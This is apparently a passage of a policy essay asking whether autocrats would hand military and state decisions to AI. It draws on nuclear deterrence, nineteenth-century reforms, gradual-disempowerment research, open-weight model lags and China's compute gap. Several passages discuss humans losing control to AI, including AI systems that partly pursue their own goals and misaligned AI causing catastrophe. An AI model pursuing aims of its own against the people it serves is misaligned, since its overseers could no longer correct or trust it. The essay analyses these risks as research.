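Conquest was the worst thing a stronger power could do to a sultan or a shogun. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have largely removed this danger for states that have them, and that advanced AI is unlikely to bring it back. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is about 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. In an earlier age, a great power could have invaded it at will unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. A rival could use AI to build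 a much larger economy and a much better army and still be unable to conquer North Korea safely.

To remove this protection, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons at once or block every one that was launched. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely, because so many steps would have to work without a realistic test. If a disarming strike depends on 1,000 steps, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 37 per cent. The defender could also add decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can know this. They suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them.

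Even if Fearon is right about invasion, a stronger state can do a lot of damage without invading. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that lets a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples include new kinds of drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Similar coercion worked in the nineteenth century. Perry opened Japan without fighting a battle, and foreign powers took ports and railway rights from China without conquering it.

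Fearon replies that a nuclear-armed state can also resist coercion when its vital interests are at stake. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea's leader probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, and American superiority has not made him give up his weapons.

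This argument is convincing for threats to the regime's survival but much less so for smaller losses, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a two-day power cut or a lost fishing ground. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to be hard to trace, so a ruler may not know whom to threaten. A nuclear-armed autocrat could therefore lose trade, influence and disputed territory to rivals with better AI. However, the Qing put up with similar losses for decades without much reform, so such losses may not put much pressure on a ruler to delegate. They would give him a good reason to automate his cyber defences, but not to hand his cabinet's work to AI.

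A threat must also seem real to the ruler before it can influence him. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The paper counts China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party loses power entirely or if China is no longer a great power. A party leader might see these two outcomes very differently. Nuclear weapons protect him quite well against a foreign army that wants to remove him, but much less against a slow loss of China's great-power status.

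Rulers may also misjudge the danger. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They also expect policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. A secure ruler could likewise dismiss reports that a rival's automated headquarters works better than his own, much as Chinese conservatives in the 1860s explained away two lost wars. A war clearly won because of AI would be harder to explain away.

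### Advice, oversight and dependence

Governments that bought rifles and railways kept people in charge of using them. In 1905 Nicholas II's government decided which regiment to send to Moscow by train, and the railway only made the journey faster. An autocrat today might hope to use AI the same way, taking its advice but making the decisions himself.

One reply is that the new tools came with people who knew how to use them and who later acted on their own. Russian railway workers did so in 1905, Ottoman officers in 1908 and soldiers of China's New Army in 1911. Their rulers still had the right to give orders but could no longer count on being obeyed.

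The historical account is accurate, but it doesn't show that a ruler has to delegate to AI. The officers and engineers became dangerous because they had political aims of their own. An AI system would be dangerous in the same way only if it had aims that conflicted with the ruler's. But the people who run the system could be dangerous even if the software worked perfectly. A few engineers who could secretly change an army's plans might be in a stronger position than the officers of 1908, who had to win over other soldiers.

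Hendrycks and colleagues expect leaders to hand over authority to AI through many small decisions, each of which saves some time or money. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI's work will be too extensive, fast and complex for people to oversee closely. An autocrat could answer that he never checked most of his officials' work either. He looked at the results, listened to informers and dismissed people who failed him. He could manage AI in much the same way as long as he could still do without it.

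Rulers may find it difficult to take authority back from AI. Stalin and Saddam could take it back from their generals after the danger passed, partly because they had other officers to appoint. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will take over the work, possibly years before it does. A cadet takes roughly 20 years to become a colonel. If cadets stopped learning to plan campaigns, a ruler who changed his mind about delegating 20 years later would have few experienced planners left. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this kind of dependence to a power grid, which no country can safely switch off.

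The premise that competing requires handing over authority is therefore fairly plausible for decisions that must be made quickly or in large numbers. Decisions about war aims and senior appointments are few and leave time for thought. A ruler could keep those for himself for much longer, although his choices would increasingly depend on the software's output.

### Whether anyone keeps power

If autocrats do delegate, they might lose power along with everyone else, or they might gain more. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a few people are more likely to end up with nearly all the power. It agrees that a state that no longer needs its citizens' work may stop serving them, but questions why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power too.

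If researchers solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, these few dozen people could ask a truthful AI whether their policies would cost them their power. If the answer was yes, they would have strong reasons to stop, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The notes give a rough guess that in this scenario a future in which all humans lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because human rulers are often selfish and incompetent.

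Kulveit and colleagues would reply that leaders who stopped delegating to AI would lose out to those who didn't. They say explicitly that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

The number of competitors seems to matter a lot here. Two presidents and a few company heads might reach an agreement, but the notes' case for gradual disempowerment is strongest with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. There, AI systems that partly pursue their own goals give their users an advantage, and people come to believe this is fine because that belief justifies what they are already doing. The notes describe this argument as more convincing than expected.

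The nineteenth-century cases can't settle the question. Clear warnings did not always stop rulers. The shogunate, for example, let the domains rearm even though it had feared their armies for two centuries. But the power the shoguns lost went to samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū. Every ruler who fell in these cases lost power to other people, because only people could take it. The cases therefore fit the prediction that a few people will hold power, but they would fit it whatever AI does.

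For the insulated ruler, the disagreement is mostly about whether delegation is a mistake. If the notes are right and his AI is reliable, he can delegate almost everything and stay in charge, so he has little reason to refuse and the argument from military defeat is hardly needed. If alignment remains unsolved, he has a much better reason to refuse, and foreign pressure matters more.

### Copying a model and reorganizing a state

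AI models spread much faster than railways did. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long models that anyone can download take to match the best closed models, which their owners sell access to but don't share. For each downloadable model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a common index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released it in November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December.

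Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best downloadable models have been about four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need, and estimates that downloadable models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. As Raschka notes, companies may keep better models private for some time before releasing them, so the gap with the best model in existence could be larger.

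States at the technological frontier took an average of five to ten years to adopt a new weapon after the first state had it. Ninety-three days is between a twentieth and a fortieth of that. This comparison overstates the speed of AI adoption, because an army that adopted a rifle had bought some, while a model can match a test score before any army has used it. The time a gunsmith needed to copy a foreign rifle would be a closer equivalent to the 93 days.

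A state also needs computers to run the models, and here China is much further behind. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public sources to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than its American competitor Nvidia. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of American export controls.

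How much the compute gap slows delegation depends on what the state wants AI to do. If Colossus 2 could run a million AI agents at once, the site in Inner Mongolia could run about 70,000. That would be a serious handicap in research, where more agents can try more ideas, but it would be plenty to replace the staff of a military headquarters, which might have a few thousand officers. The gap could therefore make China weaker without making delegation much harder. It might even encourage delegation, if a government tried to make up for having fewer agents by giving them more authority.

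Changing the state is likely to be the slowest part. In Fearon's example, AI might generate a brilliant idea for a new drone weapon, but people would still have to build factories and settle many small questions about production. The army would then have to make thousands more decisions before it could use the weapon well. The people involved would want different things and hide information from each other, and a better model wouldn't remove those conflicts.

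An army that wanted AI to run its supplies would face the same problem. Depots would have to report their stocks honestly, officers would have to obey a system that could not promote them, and someone would have to take responsibility when it sent shells to the wrong place. Officers who had been stealing supplies, as some Russian officers did in the Crimean War, would lose money and would surely oppose accurate counts. The Janissaries also stood to lose from drill, and they were the main reason the Ottomans took 52 years to get a drilled army that lasted.

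AI could shorten this stage as well. It can write the software and train the staff, and it may let a ruler replace people who resist instead of persuading them. Mahmud II had to recruit and train a new army after destroying the old one, but a ruler can copy software in an afternoon. But he needs the current officials to install it and give it accurate information, and they will know it is meant to replace those who resist. It seems reasonable to expect reorganization around AI to take years, slower than the spread of models but faster than most nineteenth-century reforms.

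### Estimates for three rulers

The table gives rough estimates for three insulated rulers who start out refusing to delegate to AI. They assume that delegation gives a clear advantage in battle, that good models stay widely available, and that the state survives. The years run from the defeat for the first two rulers, and from when a rival first gains the advantage for the nuclear-armed ruler. A successor's decision to delegate counts as the ruler's own. The percentages are guesses based on a handful of precedents, so the order of the rulers is more reliable than the numbers.

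| Ruler | Likely time until AI makes most battlefield and supply decisions | Chance of this within ten years | Chance that AI also settles war aims and senior appointments within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaten in war | 1–5 years | 80% | 15% |
| Watches a rival beaten | 3–12 years | 60% | 10% |
| Shielded by nuclear weapons | 5–20 years, if at all | 40% | 10% |

The clearest precedents are for rulers beaten in war. Satsuma, Chōshū, Stalin and Saddam all changed course within about four years of a defeat or invasion. Delegating to AI would probably take longer than changing who gives orders but less time than building railways. The main reasons to doubt that a defeated ruler would delegate are that his state may have lost its data centres and that he may trust nobody who offers to rebuild them. He might also copy Saddam and let AI direct his best troops while people he trusts guard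 the capital.

AI is much less likely to decide war aims and appointments, because Stalin and Saddam kept those decisions for themselves even when they were losing. The most likely way for a ruler to lose control of them is to depend on AI for all his information, and that dependence may take more than ten years to develop.

A ruler can explain away a rival's defeat more easily than his own. The shogunate began its army reform 20 years after Britain first defeated China. But China adopted a new military strategy two years after Iraq's defeat in 1991, perhaps because Iraq's Soviet-style equipment resembled its own. Russia introduced universal military service three years after France's defeat, but Miliutin had been preparing reforms for much longer. A ruler will probably move towards the faster end of the range if the losing army resembled his and its generals had also insisted on making every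 decision themselves.

The ruler with nuclear weapons can refuse longest, since he won't lose power over a few ships or a disputed island. He would probably still automate his cyber defences within a few years, because people are too slow for that work. Foreign pressure alone might give him only a 25 per cent chance of delegating most battlefield decisions within ten years, and threats at home raise the estimate to 40 per cent. If he comes to fear his generals more than the engineers who would replace them with AI, he may delegate even if he has lost nothing abroad.
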